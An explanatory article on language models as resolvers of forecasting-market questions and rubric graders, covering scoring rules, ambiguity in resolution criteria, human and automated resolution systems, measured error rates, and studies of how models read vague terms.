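# Language models as resolvers of ambiguous forecasting and evaluation questions

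## What it means to resolve a question

A forecasting question is a question about the future, written so that someone can answer it with a probability now and check that probability later. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and AI researchers use such questions to measure how well people and computer programs predict. Once the question's date has passed, somebody has to decide whether the event happened in the sense the question meant. That decision is the resolution, and the person, group or program that makes it is the resolver. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now resolve some of these questions, and they do something very similar when they grade other models' answers in evaluations.

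### From question to score

In an invented example, a transport analyst asks in January 2026, "Will Port Ellery's new tram line open by June 30, 2026?" The title alone is ambiguous, so she adds resolution criteria, the written rules that fix what counts as YES, by when, and according to which source. The question resolves YES if at least one passenger paying the ordinary fare travels on the line on or before June 30, local time, according to the city transport authority's website. Test runs and free preview days do not count. If the authority publishes nothing on the matter by July 31, the resolver annuls the question, cancelling it so that nobody gets a score.

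Two forecasters answer. Ana gives 80% and Ben gives 30%. On July 1 the resolver finds a notice on the website that fare-paying service began on June 24, and resolves the question YES. The usual score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0:

Ana: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
Ben: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, notes for reference that someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 and a perfect forecaster gets 0. If the resolver had ruled NO, Ana would have scored 0.64 and Ben 0.09, and Ben would have looked like the better forecaster.

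Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A simpler rule, which the forecasting platform Metaculus discusses in its *Scores FAQ*, would award the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose Ana believes 80%. Under this rule she can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points if she reports 80% and 0.80 if she claims certainty, so she gains by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.20 if she claims certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

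All of this assumes that the resolver got the outcome right. A forecaster who gave 95% to something that did happen should score 0.0025, but scores 0.9025 if the resolver wrongly rules NO. One such mistake in fifty questions adds 0.018 to the forecaster's average score. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues reported in autumn 2025 that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, led the best language model on their benchmark, ForecastBench, by 0.02 points on a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Wrong resolutions would hurt both sides of such a comparison, but they would most hurt the scores of forecasters who were confident and right.

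### Forecasting and resolving are different tasks

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a resolver decides whether it happened under the question's rules. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, distinguishes the two by what makes each good. Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen. Resolving is closer to fact-checking, where one finds evidence bearing on a claim and rules on it. If the tram opened late, that alone would not make Ana's 80% forecast a mistake, but a resolver who answered YES would be wrong.

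Whether an answer is a resolution or a forecast depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose a language model has no web access and its training data ends in March 2026. If someone asks it in July whether the Port Ellery tram opened in time, it can base a YES or NO on how often tram projects run late and how the work stood in March. That answer is a forecast rounded to 0 or 1, which discards the uncertainty. A model with web access can end up forecasting too. If the authority's site is down and the newest search result is a June 20 blog post reporting that the opening is "on track for next week", a resolver who rules YES is making a forecast based on what was known on June 20.

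A resolver that reads nothing and always answers NO can still have a respectable agreement rate (the share of questions on which two resolvers give the same verdict), because most forecasting questions resolve NO. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions automatically. Of its 1,499 questions, 1,058 (70.6%) resolved NO, and according to the paper, Metaculus's yes-or-no questions split in about the same way. Of the 1,189 market questions that Kota used, 59% resolved NO. Always answering NO would therefore give an agreement rate of about 71% on the first set and 59% on the second.

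### Where the ambiguity comes from

Even with the evidence in hand, the rules may not settle the case, most often because a term is vague. Without the analyst's criteria, "open" could mean the ribbon-cutting, the preview day or the first paid fare. A guide by the forecasting company FutureSearch, *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a robotaxi company, might announce the move, get permission to test its cars, and carry its first customer months later, and any of these could count as expanding. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a bet made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly. The two bettors ended up using an arbiter,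 who was unsure of the verdict even after giving it.

A question can also be hard to resolve because its source is unclear or doesn't publish the needed information. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any, so the market resolved NO. Whether that was the right result depends on whether the traders were betting on the launch or on the Department's statement. Metaculus' *Question checklist* tells question writers to settle this in advance and to list fallback sources if they care about the event itself. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their questions by hand, the expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources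 had never published the figure for the other two.

Deadlines can be unclear in small ways that change how a question resolves. Suppose Port Ellery's clocks run five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the first fare-paying passenger boards at 9 p.m. on June 30, which is 2 a.m. on July 1 in UTC. The analyst wrote "local time", so her question resolves YES. If she had left those words out and posted it on Metaculus, where UTC is the default, it would have resolved NO. It was also unclear whether the cultured-meat bet required the restaurant to be selling the dish at the end of 2021, or whether any earlier period of regular sales was enough.

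Finally, the facts may be in dispute. Suppose the authority reports that the first fares were paid on June 30, while a local newspaper reports that the ticket machines were down all day and everyone rode free. Naming the authority as the only source would settle the question, because nobody disputes what the authority reported, but everyone could then be scored against a false notice. A sharper definition of "open" would not help. Metaculus gives no scores on questions that cannot resolve normally, and it labels them in one of two ways. "Ambiguous" is for cases where reality is unclear, and "Annulled", introduced in April 2023, is for cases where reality is clear but the question does not cover it.

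### How people resolve questions

Human resolvers handle these cases quite differently, and much of the difference is in how far they trust the question's text and how far a person's judgment.

Metaculus relies on the text of a question to resolve it. Only its administrators can resolve public questions, and they treat the criteria as something like a legal contract, because two careful readers who understood a question differently cannot both be scored fairly. Background information on the question page counts only if the criteria need it. Administrators may clarify a question that is still open, but they are wary of changing its meaning for people who have already forecast. For a few unusually important questions, the platform names a Resolution Council in advance, an individual or group whose ruling is final. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8%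 of its questions, leaving them unscored despite careful writing and review.

Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange where people trade contracts on events, also works from the text. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract names its rules and its source, and the company uses those to decide the outcome, usually between one hour and somewhat more than twelve hours after the market closes. The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*, citing a Bloomberg interview from June 2026, reports that one staff member enters an outcome, a second determines it independently, and an AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, checks whether both match its own suggested answer. Harder cases get a further review, which can include the chief regulatory officer. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) also provides for an Outcome Review Committee. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi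 and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes this as a board committee that can make binding determinations, and adds that traders have no independent appeal beyond it.

Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, lets outsiders resolve its questions through UMA's optimistic oracle. "Optimistic" means that the system accepts a proposed outcome unless someone objects. As Polymarket describes it, a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about two more days. Kota adds that those who vote incorrectly lose part of their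 stake.

Few questions reach the vote, the best-known part of this system. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports a dispute rate of about 1.3%, and in practice the proposer resolves nearly all the other questions. That helps explain why UMA let markets restrict who may propose in August 2025, while leaving disputes open to everyone. Polymarket's initial list admitted accounts with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. Only 37 accounts qualified, and they had been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Polymarket's own documentation, however, still describes proposing as open to anyone.

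On Manifold, where people bet play money, whoever creates a question also resolves it. Manifold tells creators that they are free to use their own judgment, so they can ask questions such as "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" that no outside source could settle. They can also resolve a question to a percentage between NO and YES. Reputation is the main check on creators. Manifold tells moderators to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but to leave a poor one alone if it is defensible. Only moderators and staff can cancel a question.

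The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was an early attempt to get some of that freedom without depending on one creator's word. Researchers with technical expertise in AI volunteered to rule on questions too fuzzy for ordinary criteria. For example, someone in 2000 might have forecast that by 2020 a program could learn to play superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. The technology very plausibly arrived, but a strict reading gives NO if nobody built the program. The Council's members could instead judge whether someone with the technology of 2020 could have built it. They could also take questions that are purely matters of judgment, such as how plausible a named expert will find a given research programme in three years. The drawback is that forecasters must then predict the expert as well as the world. Gil thinks this can be worth accepting when precise wording would miss what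 the asker cares about, because a trusted arbiter can rule on the spirit of the question.

### Grading an answer has the same structure

A question about how good something will look to an expert is close to an evaluation. In a rubric-graded evaluation, a model writes an answer and a grader, either a person or another model, checks it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For example, if the task is to advise a parent whose child has a fever, one criterion might read "clearly advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". This criterion corresponds to a forecasting question's resolution criteria, the model's answer to the evidence, and the verdict of "met" or "not met" to YES or NO. The verdicts determine the points that add up to a score, so the score is only as reliable as the verdicts.

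Rubrics have similar ambiguities. "Clearly" is a vague term, and a criterion that demands the "correct dose" without naming a guideline has a missing source. A rubric's scope can be unclear in the way a forecasting question's deadline can, for example when it doesn't specify whether advice counts if the model gives it only after a follow-up question. Doctors may also disagree about whether three days is the right threshold. Unlike someone resolving a forecasting question, the grader usually has the whole answer in front of it, so the difficulty lies less in finding evidence and more in interpreting the criterion. No official notice will later prove the grader wrong, so its grades have to be checked mainly against other people's judgment.

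Bosse and colleagues also combined the two tasks in a single system, in which models graded generated questions before other models resolved them. Separate model-based checkers rated each question's quality and ambiguity as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only questions rated "great" on both could pass. After this filtering, a further check on whether a model could resolve the question, and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained.

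### Why the work is moving to models

Forecasting needs many resolved questions because we can learn little from a single outcome about whether a 70% forecast was accurate. We have to check how often events given a 70% chance happen. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of that frequency is about 4.6 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between 70% and 60% is only just detectable. Bastani and colleagues issue 500 questions every two weeks. Markets list far more. Katten and NERA's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) counts 1,198,210 contracts listed on one leading platform between October 2020 and May 2026.

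Resolving questions by hand is slow and expensive at scale. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, according to its *Question writing* guidelines, so resolution time already limits what people can ask. Bosse and colleagues measured 13 minutes per question for careful manual resolution. At that rate, their 1,499 questions would take one person about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. Kota reports that UMA's experimental model resolver costs roughly half a cent per question, or about $7.50 for the same set, and is approximately 90% accurate, which would leave some 150 of those questions wrong. Grading with rubrics also requires many judgments. Applying ten criteria to 1,000 answers from each of five models takes 50,000 verdicts, and each new model adds another 10,000.

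Ordinary software can do some of this without a language model. Polymarket uses a price feed to settle its markets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall within the hour, and half of ForecastBench's questions come from templates filled with published data series. But no data feed records the "first passenger paying the ordinary fare". Someone has to find the authority's notice, work out whether it describes a preview day or regular service, and compare the date with the rules. Kota proposes using language models for such questions, with people still deciding the cases that remain unclear.

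## How an automated resolver reaches a verdict

A language model that resolves questions usually works as an agent that can call tools such as a search engine and a page reader, look at the results, and choose its next step. It receives a question with its resolution criteria and returns a verdict, normally with links to the evidence. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch published their system's prompts along with its results, so readers can follow a question from first draft to resolution. Their agents wrote the questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025, about events due between October 15 and December 31. Other agents resolved them from January 15 to 22, 2026.

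### Screening questions before anyone forecasts

The resolver's success depends partly on checks that run months earlier. The ambiguity checker examines whether each key term has a definition or a link to one, whether every date has a year and a time zone, whether a threshold means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%", and whether some technicality could make the question resolve against its intent. It also scores how clear the source's content will be, from 0 to 100, based on whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

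The resolvability checker judges whether a later agent with the same tools could find the answer. It has to open the named source and report the value currently shown there. If it can't, Bosse and colleagues instruct it to assume that a later agent will probably fail too. The source should be 99% likely to exist when the question resolves, and a person should be able to answer the question within ten minutes. A question went forward only if it received the top rating, "very certainly yes", meaning a chance of success above 95%.

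These filters removed most of the candidate questions, but not every flaw. Bosse and colleagues hired outside forecasters to rate 149 of the generated questions, and the forecasters rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve successfully. (The paper reports 122 accepted, 25 rejected as uninteresting and 12 rejected as flawed, which adds up to 159, but its percentages fit 112 accepted.) Some problems arise only later, as when the government shutdown cut off the data for one question.

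### Reading the criteria and finding evidence

When the question comes due, the resolver has to split the criteria into separate conditions and test each one, and it can easily lose track of one while checking another. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the working notes of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike that lasted at least seven days and began between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The criteria explicitly excluded a strike that began earlier and continued into that window.

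ASUU had begun a two-week strike on October 13. Partway through its research, the agent noted that the strike was in its seventh day and concluded that the condition for YES had already been met. Two steps later it noticed the start date and corrected itself. This agent was forecasting, but a resolver needs the same reading skill, because one that stopped at the first conclusion would have returned YES on a question that resolved NO.

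Systems differ in how much freedom they give the model to search. In Kota's design, the software runs one search per question, collects up to ten sources, and gives every model the same titles, links, dates and extracts. This allows a fair comparison of how well the models reason, but they cannot look for other pages. The agents that Bosse and colleagues used choose their own searches and open pages, so they can trace a news story back to an official notice.

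UMA (2025) describes a third arrangement, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which it started in March 2025 to shadow the people who propose outcomes on Polymarket. The bot first sorts questions by type. For a bitcoin price or a baseball score, it writes a short program that fetches the figure from an exchange or a sports data service. It sends open-ended questions to Perplexity, an AI search service, and a filter deletes any sentence in the reply that has no link. The first version put one big question to Perplexity, sometimes returned invented answers, and did badly on prices and scores, for which a direct data feed is faster and more reliable.

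The resolver must also check that a relevant page meets any source limits in the criteria and covers the right period. Suppose a resolver opens the Port Ellery transport authority's website in late July and reads that trams run daily at the ordinary fare. The criteria allow this source, but the page shows only that the line is open in July. The resolver needs a dated notice or an old copy of the page to establish that a paying passenger travelled by June 30.

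Kota keeps only documents published no later than one day after the market's resolution date. Such filters can let in later information, because an old web address may now show updated content, as Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Their benchmark, FABench, tests forecasters on past events, so it has to hide everything published after the forecast date. They fetch each page and have a language model judge from the text whether all of it was public in time. They also discard the search engine's titles, snippets and dates, because the engine generates these at the time of the search and later events can affect them.

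In the runs that relied on web search alone, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their timing was unclear. A resolver can use later pages, and often has to, but it is difficult to work out what a page showed before the deadline from what it shows now.

### Choosing a verdict

Bosse and colleagues instruct their resolver to read the criteria extremely literally, even where a reasonable reader might interpret the question differently. They also tell it to find the source that the criteria name instead of stopping at a search snippet. Along with its verdict, the resolver must write an argument that would convince someone who has just lost money on the question and is looking for a loophole. The argument must include links and the exact wording of every search. In a separate field for weaknesses, the resolver must imagine that it made one subtle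 mistake and look for it. The prompt tells the resolver that its score will depend on its accuracy and on how easily a reader can spot its errors.

This makes a verdict easier to check. The project's later dataset, released by FutureSearch, also includes a written explanation and citations for each resolution, so an outside reader who doubts a verdict can start by checking its evidence.

The prompt is less helpful when a question has no valid answer. It opens by asking for YES or NO, and the verdict field accepts only "True" or "False". An agent that finds the question impossible to resolve can say so under weaknesses, but only after picking a side, and the question is annulled only if somebody reads that field and acts on it. The team used a slightly modified version of the prompt and a few questions were annulled, so the agents must have had some way to do this, but the format still pushes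 them towards YES or NO.

Other systems allow different verdicts. Kota's models choose between YES and NO. FABench drops a question if nobody can establish its outcome. UMA's bot can answer "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". "Too Early" matters because a resolver that runs before the official figures are out will find no evidence and could wrongly answer NO.

UMA added a component called the Overseer, which checks each answer's format and dates and compares the answer with the live market price. If the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, the Overseer marks the answer unsafe. It can then send the question back with a hint about what went wrong. After four failed rounds, it marks the question "Too Early" and waits five minutes before trying again.

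The price check can catch a faulty data feed, because a wrong score will clash with what traders have seen. But a market price is a forecast of the resolution, so if traders have misread the rules, a correct answer will fail the Overseer's check. The bot will then be held back on the questions where an independent reading would be most useful.

### Combining several runs

A single run can go wrong by chance, so Bosse and colleagues put each question to three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the forecasters in their study. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer became the resolution. Otherwise, a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

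The three Gemini agents agreed on 1,368 of the 1,499 questions and disagreed on 131, or 8.7%. The two with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, or nearly 5%. Each of them disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102 questions, or about 7%. The wording of the prompt therefore made some difference, but much of the disagreement came from random variation between runs. Where two of the three agents had agreed, Opus upheld their answer 74% of the time and overrode it otherwise.

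The system resolved 436 questions YES, annulled 5, and resolved the rest NO. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

Opus saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents had split, so the system could not annul a question on which they agreed. Running the same model three times helps against random errors, but three agents that all lean away from annulment will tend to agree on YES or NO when the question should be annulled. The system also used Opus least, although it is the stronger model at web research. On Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch's test of 169 web research tasks with carefully prepared answers, Opus 4.5 scores 0.537 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.463 at the low reasoning settings that the resolver used.

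### How accurate the resolutions were

Bosse and colleagues measured the system's accuracy by comparing its resolutions with those of an expert who had resolved a random 100 questions by hand. The system made four errors. It resolved one question YES that should have been NO and one NO that should have been YES, and it gave a YES or NO to two that it should have annulled.

Four errors in 100 is 4%, but the paper estimates the error rate at 4.9%. The difference comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the sample. The effect on the average is the same as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer:

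(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.049

The calculation also gives a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, the central estimate corresponds to about 73 wrong resolutions, and the ends of the interval to about 24 and 147. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which 100 questions the expert happened to receive. It does not account for any mistakes the expert may have made on them.

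An overall accuracy of about 95% combines two very different results:

| What the expert decided | Questions | System agreed |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 97 | 95 |
| Annul | 3 | 1 |

The system found the answer about 98% of the time when a question had one, but succeeded once in three attempts when a question needed annulment. So few questions needed annulment that failing at it barely affects the average. A resolver that never annulled anything could still have reached 97% on this sample.

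Three questions are far too few to measure the success rate on annulments. The same Bayesian method gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 81%. From the three annulments in the sample, the paper estimates that 3.9% of all 1,499 questions, or about 59, needed annulling. The system annulled five, so even if all five were correct, it caught only about one in twelve. The 3.9% estimate has an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the best possible catch rate could be anywhere from 4% to 30%, and the one success in three was probably lucky.

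These results also come from questions that the filters selected for clarity. Historically, 8% of questions on Metaculus have needed annulment. If the same system resolved a set with that rate, still got 98% of the answerable questions right, and caught between one in twelve and one in three of those that needed annulment, its overall accuracy would be between 91% and 93%. The real figure could well be lower, since less careful criteria would also make the answerable questions harder.

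In later work by the same group, Liptay and colleagues kept 1,417 of the 1,499 questions for a new benchmark called BTF-2. They removed questions with ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution, or an outcome that someone could have known before the question was posed. They also removed questions that had become misleading because of when agents wrote them, gathered pages for them and resolved them. The released version has 385 YES and 1,027 NO resolutions. If no resolution changed in between, the group removed 12% of the YES questions but only 3% of the NO questions. One likely reason is that some events had happened before their question opened, which would tend to produce a YES, but removing questions wrongly resolved YES would produce the same pattern.

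### Where the resolver goes wrong

To resolve a question NO, the resolver usually has to establish that something did not happen, and there may be no page that reports a non-event. For a prominent event, an empty search is good evidence that it did not happen. Bosse and colleagues note that nobody would need to search hard to find out whether the United States had attacked Greenland. They contrast this with a question on whether the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders before the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got this question wrong. They found nothing to suggest that this had happened, but additions to a sanctions list can easily go unreported.

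How much an empty search proves depends on how likely a search would be to find the event if it had happened. Suppose a resolver starts by giving an event a 30% chance, about the share of questions in the set that resolved YES. If a search would find such an event 99% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to 0.4%. If a search would find it only half the time, the chance is still 18%:

(0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70) = 0.004
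(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) = 0.18

In the second case, a resolver that answers NO will be wrong almost one time in five.

The OFAC question was also hard because the complete answer was in a database, and most agents at the time could not reliably use databases. Bosse and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they tried, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, struggled with pages where the user has to fill in a form, type into a search bar or click to load the data. The exception was OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser much as a person would. The agents also had trouble extracting particular figures from long PDFs.

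Agents often get around this by finding the same information elsewhere, such as in a newspaper report that gives a number from a closed database. But the newspaper may use a different definition or date, and Bosse and colleagues saw agents occasionally misread such second-hand accounts. For the OFAC question, a report that "several" Venezuelans faced new sanctions would not establish the number or the executive order.

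Gemini 3 Pro also tended to accept search snippets, the short extracts shown under each link in search results, at face value, without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. Bosse and colleagues connect this habit to the model's tendency not to annul questions. If a question depends on a government statistic that was never published, a resolver that accepts a snippet from an unrelated site can return a confident answer, whereas one that requires the official source will find nothing. The prompt included an explicit instruction not to stop at a snippet, but the team found that Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions poorly, so better wording might not have fixed this.

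The answer format probably also contributed, but it can't fully explain the difference, because Opus annulled five of the disputed questions and the Gemini agents would have annulled none. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* also attributes the difference to the choice of model.

The clearest example of that contrast is a question about whether the US Department of Transportation would list any fiscal year 2025 grants from its Safe Streets and Roads for All (SS4A) programme on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The agents looked in January. Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page and resolved the question based on its "last updated" date, which fell inside the window. But that date shows only when the page last changed, not when the grants first appeared or whether the department had listed some and later taken them down.

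Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer from the current page or found copies from the period in question on the Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages. A question like this resolves YES if an archived copy from the window lists the grants. A NO is harder to prove because the archive saves pages only on certain days. If the grants are missing from a copy saved on December 20 but appear in one saved on January 5, the department could have added them before or after the deadline.

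Both models are now old, and FutureSearch still uses automated resolution. Its current benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,386 resolved questions, and FutureSearch describes both the writing and the resolving as fully automated. A newer model will not necessarily do the research better. On Deep Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.493 at the low reasoning setting, below the 0.537 scored by Opus 4.5, the tiebreaker.

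## How a model reads a vague criterion

Traders who disagreed about whether Volodymyr Zelensky wore a suit in June 2025 had looked at the same photographs. They disagreed about what counts as a suit, which better research would not have settled. A resolver in that position has four options. It can apply the text literally, follow the consensus of news reports, decide that the rules give no answer and annul the question, or ask what the question's author was evidently trying to find out, which lawyers call a purposive reading.

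### Three markets, four readings

The suit market drew over $200 million in trades on Polymarket. It asked whether Zelensky would appear publicly in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025, as Wen, Zhou and Huang recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match. Traders challenged proposals of both YES and NO, and UMA's token holders settled on NO. Yet the BBC, the New York Post and other outlets had described the outfit as a suit, according to *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an article by the political economist Andrew Hall for the venture capital investor a16z crypto.

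A literal reader needs a definition of "suit" before ruling on whether Zelensky wore one. If a suit is a jacket and trousers in the same cloth, the answer depends on whether his matched. If it also needs a tie, the answer is NO. The question's purpose seems to favour YES, because Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the question was presumably about whether he would give them up. But someone who thought the question was about whether he would dress like other heads of state could still say NO. The press reports favour YES. Annulment is also defensible, since everyone knows what he wore and the problem is the question's wording.

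The Venezuelan market, with more than $6 million in trades, was about who would win the 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and he stayed in power, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto presents a choice between "official information", under which Maduro won, and a "consensus of credible reporting", under which the opposition won. The question's purpose doesn't settle which to use, because a forecaster could have wanted to know either who would get the most votes or who would govern.

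The third market asked when the 2025 US government shutdown would end. Its rules relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website did not show the shutdown as over until November 13, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.

| Market | Literal text | Author's purpose | Consensus of reporting | Annulment |
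|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's suit | Depends on the definition | Probably YES | YES | Defensible, as the term is vague |
| Venezuela's winner | Maduro, if official information comes first | Opposition for votes, Maduro for power | Opposition | Defensible, as the facts are in dispute |
| End of the shutdown | November 13 | November 12 | November 12 | No good grounds |

The letter and purpose of the criteria conflict clearly only in the shutdown market, where each leads to a definite date. An instruction to read the criteria extremely literally, like the one Bosse and colleagues gave their resolver, settles that market. It helps very little with the suit, because a literal reader who has no definition of "suit" must rely on how people normally use the word, which American judges call its ordinary meaning.

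### How well models track ordinary meaning

In 2024 a US appeals court considered whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so might predict how ordinary people use words.

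*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 short insurance disputes. An earlier survey had collected about 30 answers to each from ordinary English speakers in the United States. The researchers gave every dispute to 15 models and worded the question nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another changed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was, or was not, covered.

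Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes, and a model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations. Some inconsistency is unsurprising, since a question like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too. But when Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four most disruptive wordings, the verdicts were still unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent than most, giving the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. At the other extreme, three models each answered the plain yes-or-no question the same way in every dispute.

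GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. After the researchers used those answers to recalibrate its probabilities, it matched the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of its misses involved a policy that covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered. The prompt had asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub fits that term well enough, and the model may have overlooked that paint is not water. A resolver could make the same mistake if its prompt drew attention to one disputed term in a question with several conditions.

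Two other studies found similar instability. Jonathan Choi, whose work Purushothama and colleagues summarise, had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that verdicts shifted considerably with the phrasing. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the shifts may have been legitimate. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made subtle edits to Judge Newsom's queries until the models gave the opposite answer. This shows how easily an interested party could get the verdict it wants, but not how often ordinary differences in phrasing would reverse a verdict.

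These are mostly old models, and Purushothama and colleagues chose ones with little training beyond predicting text because the judges' argument rested on that stage of training. Newer models give steadier answers. In a follow-up by Petersen and others, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on was relatively robust to changes of wording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) likewise describes state-of-the-art models as less sensitive to framing, with some correlation to human judgments and an occasional implausible answer. This is a mixed improvement for a resolver, because a few runs with the question rephrased will expose an answer that changes with the wording, but not one that is wrong every time.

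Researchers disagree about how accurate a model must be before courts can rely on it. Martínez tested GPT-4 on real US cases about ordinary meaning and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, looking at nearly the same figures, object that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) also concludes that models are not yet ready for use in judges' chambers.

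*The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (Kruse, 2026) reports a more favourable result from having GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about what counts as a "vehicle", with realistic demographic profiles, rather than having one model state what ordinary people think. The simulated answers showed no statistically significant difference from the real ones, though this doesn't show that they are the same, and GPT-4o could have been trained on the survey's results. The approach would still suit the Zelensky question because it returns a distribution. If a resolver learned that 55% of people would call the outfit a suit, it would at least know that the word "suit" did not settle the question.

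### When the letter and the purpose conflict

The shutdown market raises a different question, which is whether to follow a clear rule when the website was a day late. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) studies conflicts of this kind, and a version from August 2026 extends the tests to newer models. Participants read a rule, its purpose and a case. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing its customers. A well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. Participants rated how far they agreed that the person in the case had broken the rule.

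The researchers compared 115 people with 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. To guard against memorised answers, they wrote scenarios that had not been online when the models were trained. Text and purpose both affected every model's verdicts, as they did people's. The researchers later repeated the test on four smaller, newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, while varying the instructions and reversing the rating scale. Text had roughly twice the effect of purpose. Across all these conditions, the models' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's.

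Models consider a rule's purpose as well as its text, but how much weight they give the text varies. In a related test that prompted models to reflect for 15 seconds, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in about 98% of cases that broke only the text and 24% of those that broke only the purpose. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 70% and 49%. Nunes and colleagues had designed the new scenarios to match the old ones, but both people and models unexpectedly gave the text less weight in the new set, and the researchers could not say exactly why.

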